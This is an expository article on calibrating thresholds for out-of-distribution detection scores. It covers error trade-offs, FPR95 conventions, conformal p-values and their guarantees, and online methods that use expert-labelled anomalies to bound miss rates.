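# Setting the threshold for any out-of-distribution score: calibration methods and their guarantees

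## Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs to a machine-learning system in use that do not come from the distribution it was built for. Inputs from that distribution are in-distribution (ID), or normal, and all others are OOD, or anomalous. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for OOD detectors, gives the example of a car photograph sent to an animal classifier. The classifier can only answer with an animal, so the detector should flag the photograph before anyone relies on that answer.

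A classifier's own confidence is a poor indicator that an input is out of distribution. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, note that networks trained to read handwritten digits often assign 91% confidence to random noise. In medicine, such an error can cause harm. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, describe a system that classifies brain scans as healthy or as showing Alzheimer's disease. A scan that shows another disease should go to a doctor instead of receiving either label.

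What counts as in-distribution is partly a decision. Zhang and colleagues count a blurred photograph of a dog as in-distribution for a dog classifier because a person would still call it a dog, but they find that many detectors tend to flag such photographs.

### What a score does

Most detectors have two parts. A score is a function s that gives each input x a single number, and a threshold λ turns the number into a decision. By the commoner convention a higher score means a more normal input, so the detector flags x when s(x) falls below λ. Zhang and colleagues use the reverse convention, and a change of sign converts one into the other. Four scores recur throughout the literature:

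- Maximum softmax probability is the probability that a classifier gives to its top class. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it as a baseline.
- The energy score, from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, combines the classifier's raw outputs for all classes by taking the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials.
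- Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the network's internal features for an input to the nearest class average, in units that allow for how widely the features spread. Its negative serves as the score.
- Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from those features to the closest training examples, again with the sign reversed.

### Two errors and one threshold

A false alarm is a normal input that the detector flags, and a miss is an OOD input that it accepts. The false-alarm rate at threshold λ is the probability that s(x) < λ when x is normal, and the miss rate is the probability that s(x) ≥ λ when x is OOD. Power is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags, which equals one minus the miss rate.

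Raising the threshold can add false alarms and remove misses, but it can't do the reverse. Once the score is fixed, someone has to decide which error to limit and how much of the other to accept. Vishwakarma and colleagues argue that a miss is the worse error in medical diagnosis, because a false alarm only sends a scan to an expert unnecessarily. An operator with few staff to review flagged inputs might have to weigh the two errors differently.

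Vishwakarma and colleagues test their method on simulated scores that make the trade-off between the two kinds of error easy to compute. Normal and OOD scores both follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with standard deviation 4, but the normal mean is 5.5 and the OOD mean is −6. Five per cent of a Gaussian lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean, so accepting 95% of normal inputs puts the threshold at 5.5 − 1.645 × 4, or about −1.08. That threshold is 1.23 standard deviations above the OOD mean, so the detector misses the roughly 11% of OOD inputs that score above it. To reduce misses to 5%, the threshold must rise to −6 + 1.645 × 4, or about 0.58, where the detector accepts only about 89% of normal inputs. Someone who cared equally about both error rates would choose the midpoint between the two means.

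| Rule | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 95% of normal inputs | −1.08 | 5% | 11% |
| Minimise the average of the two error rates | −0.25 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Flag 95% of OOD inputs | 0.58 | 11% | 5% |

Neither error rate depends on how common OOD inputs are, but the number of errors of each kind does. In the simulation, one input in five is OOD. Among 1,000 inputs, the threshold of −1.08 gives 40 false alarms and about 22 misses, while 0.58 gives about 87 false alarms and 10 misses. The stricter threshold catches about 12 more anomalies and sends about 47 more normal inputs for inspection. The scores alone can't determine whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

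### ROC curves, AUROC and FPR95

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots power against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. In the Gaussian example, the curve passes through 89% power at 5% false alarms and 95% power at 11%. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random normal input scores higher than a random OOD input, as Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) explain in *OpenOOD*, the first version of the benchmark. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and the Gaussian example gives about 98%.

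*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) points out that the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an input is under the OOD distribution and under the normal one, has the best possible curve, with the highest power at every false-alarm rate. In practice nobody knows either distribution, so researchers keep proposing substitute scores, whose ranking depends on the data. Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods and found no overall winner. With CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) as normal data and fairly similar images as OOD, nearest-neighbour distance reached an AUROC of 90.6%, against 88.0% for maximum softmax probability. On the much larger ImageNet-1K the order reversed, with 71.1% for nearest-neighbour distance and 76.0% for maximum softmax probability. A thresholding method that works with only one score is therefore risky to rely on.

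AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, so it can't be used to choose one. It is usually reported with FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. The meaning of FPR95 depends on which class a paper treats as positive. If ID inputs are positive, FPR95 is the miss rate when the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs. If OOD inputs are positive, it is the false-alarm rate when the detector flags 95% of OOD inputs.

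Both usages are current, even within one project. Yang and colleagues treat ID as positive, so their FPR95 is a miss rate. Zhang and colleagues, in the next version of the same benchmark, treat OOD as positive, so theirs is a false-alarm rate. Papers from 2026 also differ. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses FPR95 for the miss rate, while *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a reinforcement-learning benchmark, uses it for the false-alarm rate. Vishwakarma and colleagues warn that their "false positive" is the opposite of the one in the statistical literature on conformal methods. The meaning of "miss" varies too. *Diffusion-Based Multi-Class Normality for OOD Detection* (2026), which concerns counterfeit prints, uses "missed" for authentic prints that the detector rejects, which are false alarms.

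The choice of positive class can change FPR95 a great deal. In the Gaussian example both readings give 11%, but only because the two distributions have the same spread. If the OOD standard deviation were 8 instead of 4, a threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs would miss 27% of OOD inputs, while one that flags 95% of OOD inputs would falsely flag 66% of normal inputs. The same detector on the same data could therefore have an FPR95 of 27% in one paper and 66% in another, with an AUROC of about 90% in both.

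### How thresholds were first chosen

For some years researchers could largely avoid choosing a threshold. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and showing how to turn existing datasets into tests for it. Their measures included areas under curves, which rank scores without fixing a threshold.

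Researchers who needed a threshold usually set it to accept 95% of normal inputs. To do this, they scored normal data that the model did not train on, sorted the scores, and placed the threshold so that 5% of them fell below it. Liu and colleagues similarly choose a threshold that classifies "a high fraction" of in-distribution inputs correctly. The rule is still standard. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) computes its threshold once, after training, from a validation split with 10% held-out normal data, and recommends recomputing it only if the task changes significantly.

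The rule is practical because developers have plenty of normal data before deployment but have not yet seen the variety of OOD inputs that will arrive afterwards (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025, *ASAT*). However, it places no limit on misses. Lee and colleagues had earlier tested a CIFAR-10 classifier with a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images. The baseline detector missed 86% of pictures from LSUN, a collection of scenes such as bedrooms and churches. A new training method reduced the misses to about 61%.

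Yamada and colleagues also cite high miss rates under the 95% rule, from 32% to 91% in the OpenOOD benchmark with CIFAR-10 as normal data. Vishwakarma and colleagues had earlier given a range of 60% to 96% for the benchmark, without naming the normal data. At the top of either range, a detector accepts more than nine in ten anomalies while its false-alarm rate stays at the intended 5%.

The ranges depend on the scores and the test images as much as on the rule. DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, trained a network to output its own confidence. With photographs of house numbers as normal data and a pool of scene and object images as OOD, one of their models missed 4.2% of the OOD images when it accepted 95% of the normal ones. With CIFAR-10 as normal data, the same architecture missed 28.9%. A user who knows only that a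 detector accepts 95% of normal inputs therefore cannot tell how many OOD inputs it will miss.

Some authors reverse the rule. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) sets the threshold so that the detector catches a chosen share of the OOD test data, such as 95%. This is a reasonable way to compare methods on a benchmark, but using it in deployment requires OOD examples that developers usually lack.

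DeVries and Taylor were unusual at the time in treating the choice of threshold as a separate problem. A developer with a small set of OOD examples can try many thresholds and keep the one with the lowest detection error, which is the average of the false-alarm and miss rates. For a developer with no OOD examples, they proposed using held-out normal inputs that the classifier gets wrong as a substitute. An input the classifier mislabels should receive low confidence, much as an unfamiliar one does, so a threshold that separates right answers from wrong ones should roughly separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

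One study tested setting the threshold with misclassified images instead of real OOD examples, using CIFAR-10 and three network architectures. The substitution raised the detection error of the study's learned confidence score from 10.9% to 12.7%, from 9.7% to 10.6% and from 9.1% to 10.8%. It raised the error of maximum softmax probability less, by at most 0.6 percentage points. The threshold set with misclassified images was also higher than the best OOD threshold in every test, so the detector erred towards false alarms rather than misses.

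Using misclassified inputs as stand-ins for anomalies worked rather well as a rule of thumb, but it doesn't guarantee either error rate. The method depends on these inputs scoring like the anomalies that turn up in use, and results on a few image datasets can't show that this holds in general. There may also be too few stand-ins, since a classifier that is wrong on 4% of 1,000 held-out images provides only 40.

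### From a rule of thumb to a guarantee

These early methods lack a link between the data that set the threshold and the error rate the user will get. A wrapper is a procedure that provides this link. It takes a score s, a calibration set (data kept out of training and used only to set the threshold), and a level α, the largest error rate the user will accept. It returns a threshold λ, with a guarantee that the chosen error rate stays within α under stated assumptions. Many wrappers also take a failure probability δ, the chance, over the draw of calibration data, that the guarantee does not hold.

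The 95% rule is nearly a wrapper. It accepts any score, uses held-out normal data and has an α of 5%. But 5% is the false-alarm rate on the held-out sample, and the rule doesn't bound how far the rate on future inputs may exceed it. A wrapper gives such a bound, and the guarantee is score-agnostic if it holds for every possible score. A score-agnostic guarantee doesn't make a weak score useful. A detector that scored inputs at random could meet a 5% limit on false alarms, but it would then miss about 95% of anomalies.

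Researchers disagree about what should go into the calibration set, and their positions match the rows of the Gaussian table fairly closely. Some would set the threshold from normal data, because developers have plenty of it and can limit false alarms by ranking each new score among the calibration scores (a conformal p-value). Others, including Vishwakarma and colleagues and Yamada and colleagues, would set it from anomalies that experts label while the system runs, because the miss rate can be measured only on real anomalies. A third approach derives the threshold from a model of the data or of the consequences of errors. *DetectViT* (2026), which detects inputs carrying a hidden trigger planted by an attacker, assumes that the scores of clean inputs are roughly Gaussian and sets the threshold three standard deviations from their mean. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* describes minimising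 the two error rates, weighted by how serious each error is.

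## The view that normal data should set the threshold

Supporters of this view set the threshold from normal data alone, choosing it to limit false alarms, mainly because nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong. Laxhammar and Falkman described this problem for maritime surveillance in *Online Detection of Anomalous Sub-trajectories* (2012). A vessel that stops unexpectedly, speeds or leaves its usual route may be smuggling, heading for a collision or controlled by hijackers. Such events are rare and take many forms, whereas data from ordinary voyages is plentiful. A coastguard that tuned its threshold on past smuggling cases couldn't know how often that threshold would miss a hijacking.

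The approach is a form of hypothesis testing. The null hypothesis is that a new input comes from the same distribution as the normal data, and the detector flags the input if its score would be surprisingly low under that hypothesis. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that the threshold would be easy to set if developers knew the exact distribution of normal scores. Developers don't know it, and the score often comes from a model too complex to analyse, but they can still limit false alarms using a sample of normal scores, without modelling the normal data or the anomalies.

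A known limit on false alarms also helps operators plan. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, note that developers often choose thresholds by intuition or by eye, and then can't tell how often the detector will flag normal inputs. Too many false alarms waste staff time and lead people to distrust the system. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), on time-series anomalies, shows how to convert a false-alarm limit into a workload. With one reading every ten seconds, a limit of one false alarm per 1,000 normal readings allows roughly one every three hours. A 5% limit would allow 432 a day.

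### The rank argument

Suppose a developer has a score s and a calibration set of n normal inputs. The conformal p-value of a new input x is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at or below s(x)) / (n + 1),

and the detector flags x when p(x) ≤ α. Bates and colleagues use the same formula. Authors whose scores are higher for unusual inputs, including Hennhöfer and colleagues, count the calibration scores at or above s(x) instead.

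The guarantee is that a normal input gets a p-value of α or less with probability at most α. To prove it, suppose that x is normal and that no two of the n + 1 scores are equal. The calibration inputs and x are exchangeable, which means that every order of them was equally likely, so the score of x is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the lowest) to n + 1. The numerator of p(x) is this rank, so p(x) is equally likely to be 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1), and so on up to 1. It is α or less only when the rank is at most α(n + 1). The number of such ranks is α(n + 1) rounded down to a whole number, so the probability is that whole number divided by n + 1, which is never more than α.

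With 99 calibration scores and α = 0.05, the detector flags x if s(x) is among the five lowest of the 100 scores, meaning that at most four calibration scores are at or below it. The threshold λ is therefore the fifth smallest calibration score, and the detector flags x when s(x) < λ. A normal input ranks among the lowest five with probability exactly 5%.

In general, the threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. If k is zero, the detector can't flag anything. A 5% level therefore needs at least 19 calibration inputs, a 1% level needs 99, and a level of one in 1,000 needs 999. Rounding has little effect once the set is larger than this. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) shows that, without ties, the error rate is at most 1/(n + 1) below α.

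A p-value of 0.03 means that at most 3% of normal inputs would get a p-value that low, not that the input has a 3% chance of being normal. The 5% in the example is an average over possible calibration sets, so the rate for a particular detector can be somewhat higher or lower.

### Why the formula adds 1

The added 1 counts the new input itself as one of the n + 1 inputs in the line. Without it, p(x) would be the share of calibration scores at or below s(x), so an input that scored below all of them would get a p-value of zero, and a detector would flag it at any level. That would overstate the evidence, because a normal input scores below all n calibration inputs with probability 1/(n + 1).

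The usual rule of accepting 95% of held-out normal inputs has the same flaw. With 20 held-out scores, it sets the threshold at the second-lowest score. A new normal input falls below that threshold if its score is one of the two lowest of the 21, which happens 9.5% of the time. The added 1 lowers the threshold to the lowest of the 20 scores and the false-alarm rate to 4.8%.

| Calibration inputs | False-alarm rate without the added 1 | False-alarm rate with it |
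|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 0% (never flags) |
| 20 | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 5.9% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.1% | 5.0% |

Angelopoulos and colleagues also explain the correction as a stricter limit on the calibration set. A developer who wants a false-alarm rate of α should choose a threshold whose rate on the n calibration inputs is at most α − (1 − α)/n. For 99 inputs and a 5% level, that limit is 4.04%, or four inputs. The small gap between 5% and 4.04% allows for having only a sample, and it shrinks as the sample grows. With thousands of calibration inputs, the old rule and the conformal one are practically the same, and the main advantage of the conformal rule is a proof that states its assumptions.

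### Why any score will do

The proof uses only the order of the scores. The new input's rank is uniform whether or not the scores are Gaussian, and whether they come from a neural network or a handwritten formula. The guarantee therefore holds for any score, even random scores that are useless for finding anomalies.

For the same reason, transforming the scores without changing their order doesn't change any decision. Removing the logarithm from the energy score, for example, would give very different numbers in the same order. The threshold would change along with the scores, and the detector would flag the same inputs. A rule based on means and standard deviations, such as the one in DetectViT, lacks this property. Taking logarithms changes which scores lie three standard deviations from the mean, so the developer's choice of scale affects which inputs are flagged.

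Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, separate designing scores, which is the work of OOD detection researchers, from interpreting them, which is done with conformal methods. A team can switch to a better score, run the calibration inputs through it and keep the same guarantee without a new proof.

The guarantee holds only for p-values computed from ranks, however. Hennhöfer and colleagues offer a variant that fits a smooth curve to the calibration scores and computes p-values from it. Unlike ranks, the curve can give very small p-values even when the calibration set is small. They warn that this variant is not conformal and has no finite-sample guarantee, because its accuracy depends on how well the curve fits the tail.

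### What a wrapper needs

This kind of wrapper needs a single ordering of inputs, a score that the developer fixes before calibration, exchangeability, and a rule for ties.

Ranking inputs requires a score that puts them all in one order. Suppose a detector produces two scores and flags an input when either falls below its own 5% threshold. If different normal inputs fall below each threshold, the false-alarm rate can reach 10%. The developer can avoid this by combining the scores into one number before calibration.

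The inequality in the p-value must also match the direction of the score. Novello and colleagues use a score that is higher for OOD inputs, but their printed p-value formula keeps the inequality from Bates and colleagues, whose score is lower for OOD inputs. A detector that followed this formula would flag the most ordinary-looking inputs and accept the strangest ones. Its false-alarm rate would still be within α, so checking that rate wouldn't reveal the mistake. This is probably a slip of notation, since a later formula in the paper has the direction right.

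The need for a fixed score is easiest to see with nearest-neighbour distance. Suppose a developer includes the calibration inputs among the stored examples that the detector measures distances to. Each calibration input is then at distance zero from itself, so it gets the highest possible score. Any new input, however normal, scores lower than all of them and gets a p-value of 1/(n + 1). With 99 calibration inputs and a 5% level, the detector flags every new input. Other scores that learn from the calibration data also make the calibration inputs look more normal than new ones, so the detector flags too many normal inputs, though the effect is usually less extreme.

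Some detectors break this requirement even when used correctly. Hennhöfer and colleagues list five in PyOD, a Python library of anomaly detectors: COPOD, ECOD, LOCI, SOS and COF. Their scoring functions do not stay fixed after training, so the p-values are not valid. "Any score" therefore means any score from a fixed function.

Exchangeability is weaker than independence. It requires only that a new normal input could have swapped places with any calibration input. If a hospital shuffles an archive of normal scans and draws some for calibration and others for testing, the draws are exchangeable even though each one affects what is left. Data collected over time are often not exchangeable. If normal scores in the Gaussian example drifted down by two points after calibration, the threshold of −1.08 would flag nearly 13% of normal inputs instead of 5%.

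*Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026), which tries to detect false data from pedestrian-counting sensors, names exchangeability as the main obstacle to a conformal threshold in its setting. *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data* (2026) treats exchangeability as an assumption to test. The project looks for faulty stretches of data from ATLAS, a particle detector at CERN, and sets its threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate on clean reference data. The data it must judge come from weeks earlier or later, so it also measures the false-alarm rate on clean data from those periods. Any team with some verified normal data from actual use can run the same check.

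Ties need a rule because the proof assumed that all scores differ. The formula above counts calibration scores equal to s(x) as lower, which raises the p-value and makes a flag less likely. The guarantee still holds, but the detector can lose power. Suppose a score takes only whole numbers from 0 to 10, and 8% of normal inputs get a 0. At a 5% level, the threshold will usually be 0, and the detector then flags nothing because no input can score below 0. Counting only the scores strictly below s(x) can instead make the detector flag too many inputs. If every input had the same score, each would get a p-value of 1/(n + 1). With 99 calibration inputs, that is 0.01, so the detector would flag every input at the 5% level.

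Laxhammar and Falkman break ties at random, which makes the false-alarm rate exactly α. In the example with whole numbers, the detector would flag about five-eighths of the inputs that score 0. But two identical inputs can receive different decisions, which may be hard to explain to the people affected.

### From conformal prediction to anomaly detection

Statisticians used ranks in this way long before machine learning. Angelopoulos and colleagues connect the idea to work on tolerance regions by Wilks in the early 1940s and to the rank tests that followed. Conformal prediction dates from the late 1990s, when Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their colleagues looked for error guarantees that would hold for any model's predictions. Their method pairs a new input with every possible label, calculates a p-value for each pair, and keeps the labels whose p-values are above α. The remaining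 set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α. Anomaly detection is simpler because it needs only one p-value, for the input itself. Novello and colleagues credit Vovk and others with one of the first such methods, in 2003.

Laxhammar and Falkman (2011), in *Sequential Conformal Anomaly Detection in trajectories based on Hausdorff distance*, applied the theory to the tracks of moving objects. Their general algorithm, the Conformal Anomaly Detector, has no separate calibration set. When a new track arrives, the algorithm scores every track in the collection against all the others and ranks the new one. No score is fixed in advance, but because the algorithm treats old and new tracks the same way, a normal new track is still equally likely to take any rank. If the normal tracks are independent draws from one distribution, the share of them that the detector flags should settle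 close to α over time.

With this design, the detector must rescore the whole growing collection for every new track, and someone must keep anomalies out of the collection. Having people check every track would defeat the purpose of an automatic detector, so Laxhammar and Falkman suggest that people check only the flagged tracks and that all tracks except confirmed anomalies join the collection. An anomaly that the detector misses would then join the collection as an example of normal behaviour.

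Laxhammar and Falkman (2015), in *Inductive conformal anomaly detection for sequential detection of anomalous sub-trajectories*, avoided repeated computation by splitting the data in two, an idea that Papadopoulos and colleagues had introduced for conformal prediction in 2002. One part trains the score and the other calibrates it, so the calibration scores are calculated only once. This section describes that version, in which the developer has to design only the score. In a test on real vessel tracks, the share of tracks that the detector flagged matched the chosen level. Because the tracks had no labels, the test could not show how many alarms were worth investigating.

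Bates and colleagues later brought the method to a wider statistical audience. They called it a wrapper for one-class classifiers (models trained only on normal data) and asked how it behaves when one calibration set is reused for many new inputs. Researchers have since applied it well beyond surveillance. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026), for instance, applies the same false-alarm bound to the behaviour of agents built on large language models.

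### The nonconform package

Hennhöfer and colleagues created nonconform, a Python package for people who would not program the method themselves. The user chooses a detector from PyOD or from scikit-learn, a general machine-learning library, or supplies a custom one. The package sets aside part of the normal data, trains the detector on the rest, calculates p-values for new inputs and returns decisions. It can also calibrate a detector that is already in use if the user has normal data that the detector was not trained on. It converts all scores to the same direction to avoid flagging the most normal inputs by mistake.

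In the main demonstration, the package set aside 1,000 normal examples from Statlog Shuttle, a public benchmark dataset. The score came from Isolation Forest, which rates an input as unusual if a few random splits separate it from the rest of the data. The package's standard selection step limited the expected share of flags that are wrong to 20%, which is different from limiting the false-alarm rate. In the run that Hennhöfer and colleagues report, 18% of the flagged inputs were normal, and the detector caught 99% of the anomalies.

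Another test, with 50 repetitions, varied the amount of normal data between 250 and 1,000 examples and showed how a small calibration set limits power. With 250 examples, half of them for calibration, no p-value can be lower than 1/126, or about 0.8%, however strange the input. Methods that reuse examples for both training and calibration give finer p-values but have weaker guarantees. The remaining demonstrations cover a method of reweighting the calibration data after a shift, an alarm for gradual change in a stream of 2,000 inputs, and a correction that accounts for unlucky calibration sets but reduces power somewhat.

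Hennhöfer and colleagues call these practical demonstrations rather than a full evaluation, and all of them use the same score and dataset. The demonstrations show that the software works as intended in a favourable case. The 18% result comes from a single run, so it can't confirm a limit that applies to the average over many runs. The 99% detection rate mostly shows that Isolation Forest separates the anomalies in this dataset well.

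### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee does not cover misses. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector in the Gaussian example misses 11% of anomalies. If the OOD scores had a different average, the calibration data, threshold and guarantee would stay the same, but the miss rate would change. With the same spread, it would be 61% if OOD scores averaged 0 instead of −6, and 99% if they averaged 8, where anomalies score as more normal than the normal inputs do on average.

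The score determines which anomalies the detector can find. Laxhammar and Falkman illustrate this with two groups of normal points, one tightly packed and one loose. An anomaly just outside the tight group can be closer to its neighbours than the points in the loose group are to theirs, so nearest-neighbour distance does not single it out. The local outlier factor does, because it compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. Both scores can have the same 5% limit on false alarms, but only the local outlier factor would find this anomaly. The difference matters for ships because their tracks run much closer together in a harbour than on the open sea.

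Hennhöfer and colleagues conclude that reliable detection comes from decision rules with guarantees, not from better scores alone. They are right about false alarms, but the score matters more for misses. They themselves warn that a weak score can yield valid p-values but few discoveries. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in applying conformal prediction.

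A user who worries about misses can raise α, but can't tell from normal data how much this would lower the miss rate. The ATLAS project measures detection separately, by adding artificial faults to its data and counting how many the detector finds. It also compares detectors at the same false-alarm rate, since a detector that raises more false alarms tends to catch more faults. Such results carry over to real faults only if the artificial ones resemble them.

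No method that uses normal data alone can put a useful limit on how many anomalies a detector misses. A detector that accepts most normal inputs accepts a range of scores, and every anomaly might score within that range. The detector would then miss them all, and no amount of normal data could rule this out. Setting such a limit requires either examples of real anomalies or assumptions about what they are like.

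## The view that labelled anomalies should set the threshold

A threshold set from normal data alone can't guarantee a limit on missed anomalies, so supporters of this view set it from real anomalies that experts label while the system is in use. Vishwakarma and colleagues argue for this approach in fields such as medicine, where they consider misses worse than false alarms. Anomalies collected before deployment aren't enough, because those that arrive later may be of a different kind and have a different miss rate.

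When the detector flags a scan, a hospital doctor has to look at it anyway, and the doctor's verdict shows whether the scan was anomalous. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CHILD*, describe physician review of uncertain cases as part of the routine workflow, not an additional burden. They also regard accepted anomalies as the most serious error in medical imaging.

A detector that flagged every input would miss no anomalies but save no expert time. The aim is therefore the lowest threshold with a miss rate of at most α, since that threshold accepts the most normal inputs. This target depends only on how anomalies score, so it stays the same if anomalies become rarer or normal scores drift.

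### The algorithm

The method works with any fixed score. The user chooses the limit α, the failure probability δ and a spot-check probability p. The threshold starts at infinity, so every input goes to an expert. The system then repeats four steps for each new input:

1. If the score is at or below the current threshold, the system flags the input and an expert labels it as normal or OOD.
2. If the score is above the threshold, the system accepts the input but still sends it to an expert with probability p.
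3. Using all the anomalies that experts have found so far, the system estimates the miss rate at every candidate threshold on a grid.
4. It adds a margin for sampling error to each estimate and moves to the lowest threshold at which the total is at most α.

If no candidate passes, experts keep labelling everything. With α = 5%, none can pass until the margin has shrunk to five percentage points. The first candidate to pass usually lies above every anomaly found so far, because the estimated miss rate there is zero. Such a threshold accepts only the most normal-looking inputs. As experts find more anomalies, the margin shrinks and the threshold falls towards its target, which is 0.58 in the Gaussian example.

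### Estimating misses from partly labelled data

Spot checks let experts find anomalies that the detector accepts, which they would otherwise never see. The checks cover only a share of the accepted inputs, so the estimate has to correct for the unchecked ones.

Suppose 1,000 anomalies arrive and the detector flags 950 of them. Experts label all 950 and spot-check each accepted input with probability p = 0.2, so they label about 10 of the 50 anomalies that the detector missed. The miss rate among labelled anomalies is then 10 in 960, or about 1%, although the true rate is 5%. Vishwakarma and colleagues correct this by giving each spot-checked anomaly a weight of 1/p = 5. The 10 anomalies then count as 50, and the estimated miss rate is 50 in 1,000, or 5%.

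The correction works on average because an accepted anomaly counts as 1/p with probability p and as zero otherwise. Since p × 1/p = 1, its average contribution is the same as if an expert were certain to label it. This is true whatever the threshold was when the anomaly arrived, so the system can use old labels to assess new thresholds. For any candidate threshold, the system adds up the weights of the anomalies that scored above that threshold and divides by the number of anomalies.

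The proof that the estimate is unbiased requires dividing by that full number, but nobody knows how many anomalies went unlabelled. In their later work, Yamada and colleagues instead divide by the sum of the weights, which is 950 + 50 in the example. The resulting ratio isn't exactly unbiased, but they prove that the weighted errors average zero, which is all the margin requires.

### A margin for all times and thresholds

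Standard margins of error assume independent observations, but these are not independent. The current threshold depends on all the earlier labels, and it determines whether a new anomaly is certain to be labelled or only has a chance of it. An early run of low-scoring anomalies would lower the threshold and so reduce the number of labels that experts give later.

Vishwakarma and colleagues handle this by showing that the accumulated error is a martingale, a running total whose expected next change is zero given everything that has happened so far. A gambler's winnings on fair coin tosses are the usual example. The gambler can base each stake on past results, but the expected gain from the next toss is still zero. Similarly, past labels can affect the next anomaly's weight, but the error it adds is still zero on average.

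The margin must also hold at all times, because the system chooses a new threshold after every input. A margin that holds with 80% probability at any one moment is much less likely to hold at all of 100,000 moments. The law of the iterated logarithm describes how far a running total strays over unlimited time. Its largest excursions after n steps grow like √(n log log n), so a margin on the average has to shrink like √(log log n / n). Covering all times widens the margin only modestly, since log log n rises from about 1.9 at a thousand steps to 2.6 at a million. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, prove under mild conditions that if a predetermined margin shrinks faster than this, the error rate will certainly exceed the limit at some point.

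Choosing the lowest threshold that passes creates another problem, because it favours candidates whose estimates are too low by chance. Vishwakarma and colleagues guard against this by dividing the failure probability among all L candidates. Their margin is

√( (3c/N) × [2 log log(3cN/2) + log(2L/δ)] ),

where N is the number of anomalies found so far and the logarithms are natural. The factor c equals 1 while experts label everything and rises once some anomalies carry the larger weight 1/p. At a 5% miss rate, it widens the margin by roughly 10% if p is 0.2 and by roughly 40% if p is 0.05.

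### The theorem and its assumptions

Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the miss rate stays within α at every moment after a start-up period. For δ = 0.2, this period ends when experts have found about 640 anomalies. The theorem also bounds the wait for the first usable threshold. The wait is roughly proportional to 1/(γα²), where γ is the share of inputs that are OOD, so halving α makes the wait about four times as long. Yamada and colleagues saw this pattern when they simulated their own version of the method with one input in five OOD. The first threshold arrived after 672 inputs for α = 10%, 2,534 for 5% and 66,004 for 1%.

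The theorem assumes that inputs are independent draws from a fixed mixture of normal and OOD data. If the anomalies change, the guarantee no longer holds, although the system can adapt by using only recent labels. The method also needs a fixed score and experts whose labels are always correct.

Another assumption is that scores have sub-Gaussian tails, meaning that extreme values are about as rare as under a bell curve. This seems unnecessary for the limit on misses, since the proof uses only whether each anomaly is accepted or flagged, not the size of its score. If so, the guarantee holds for any score, like the conformal one.

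Setting the threshold to limit misses also leaves the false-alarm rate uncontrolled. If OOD scores in the Gaussian example averaged 0 instead of −6, a threshold that missed 5% of OOD inputs would flag about 61% of normal inputs.

### The stationary experiments

Vishwakarma and colleagues tested the method with α = 0.05, δ = 0.2 and p = 0.2, repeating each experiment ten times. They used 100,000 simulated inputs with Gaussian scores, and image data from OpenOOD in which CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 supplied the normal images. On the images they tested six scores, including the energy score, Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance.

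When the anomalies stayed the same throughout, the usual 95% rule and an adaptive threshold with no margin for error both exceeded the 5% limit on misses. Adaptive thresholds with a margin kept misses below 5% and eventually came close to the best possible threshold.

The first usable threshold took longer to reach when anomalies were rarer. In the simulations it took about 1,770 inputs when 20% were OOD, 3,549 at 10%, 7,054 at 5% and 14,167 at 2.5%. In each case, experts had found about 354 anomalies by then. Getting the miss rate to within one percentage point of the allowed 5% took far longer, about 40,000 inputs on average at 20% OOD and 93,000 at 2.5%. These averages are rough, since the standard deviation at 20% was nearly as large as the average.

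### How many anomalies the proof requires

Vishwakarma and colleagues considered the constants in the theorem's margin too pessimistic in practice, so their experiments used smaller ones and dropped the term for the number of candidate thresholds. To choose the constants, they simulated 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, repeated this 100 times, and looked for a margin that failed less than 5% of the time. They appear to have counted failures at each toss separately, whereas the theorem concerns a failure at any time.

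The theorem reserves half of δ for the margin. With δ = 0.2 and 1,000 candidate thresholds, the margin from the proven formula falls to five percentage points only after about 17,450 anomalies. If 2.5% of inputs were OOD, experts would have to label about 700,000 inputs before the detector accepted any. None of the simulations at that rate could have reached this point, because their 100,000 inputs contained only about 2,500 anomalies.

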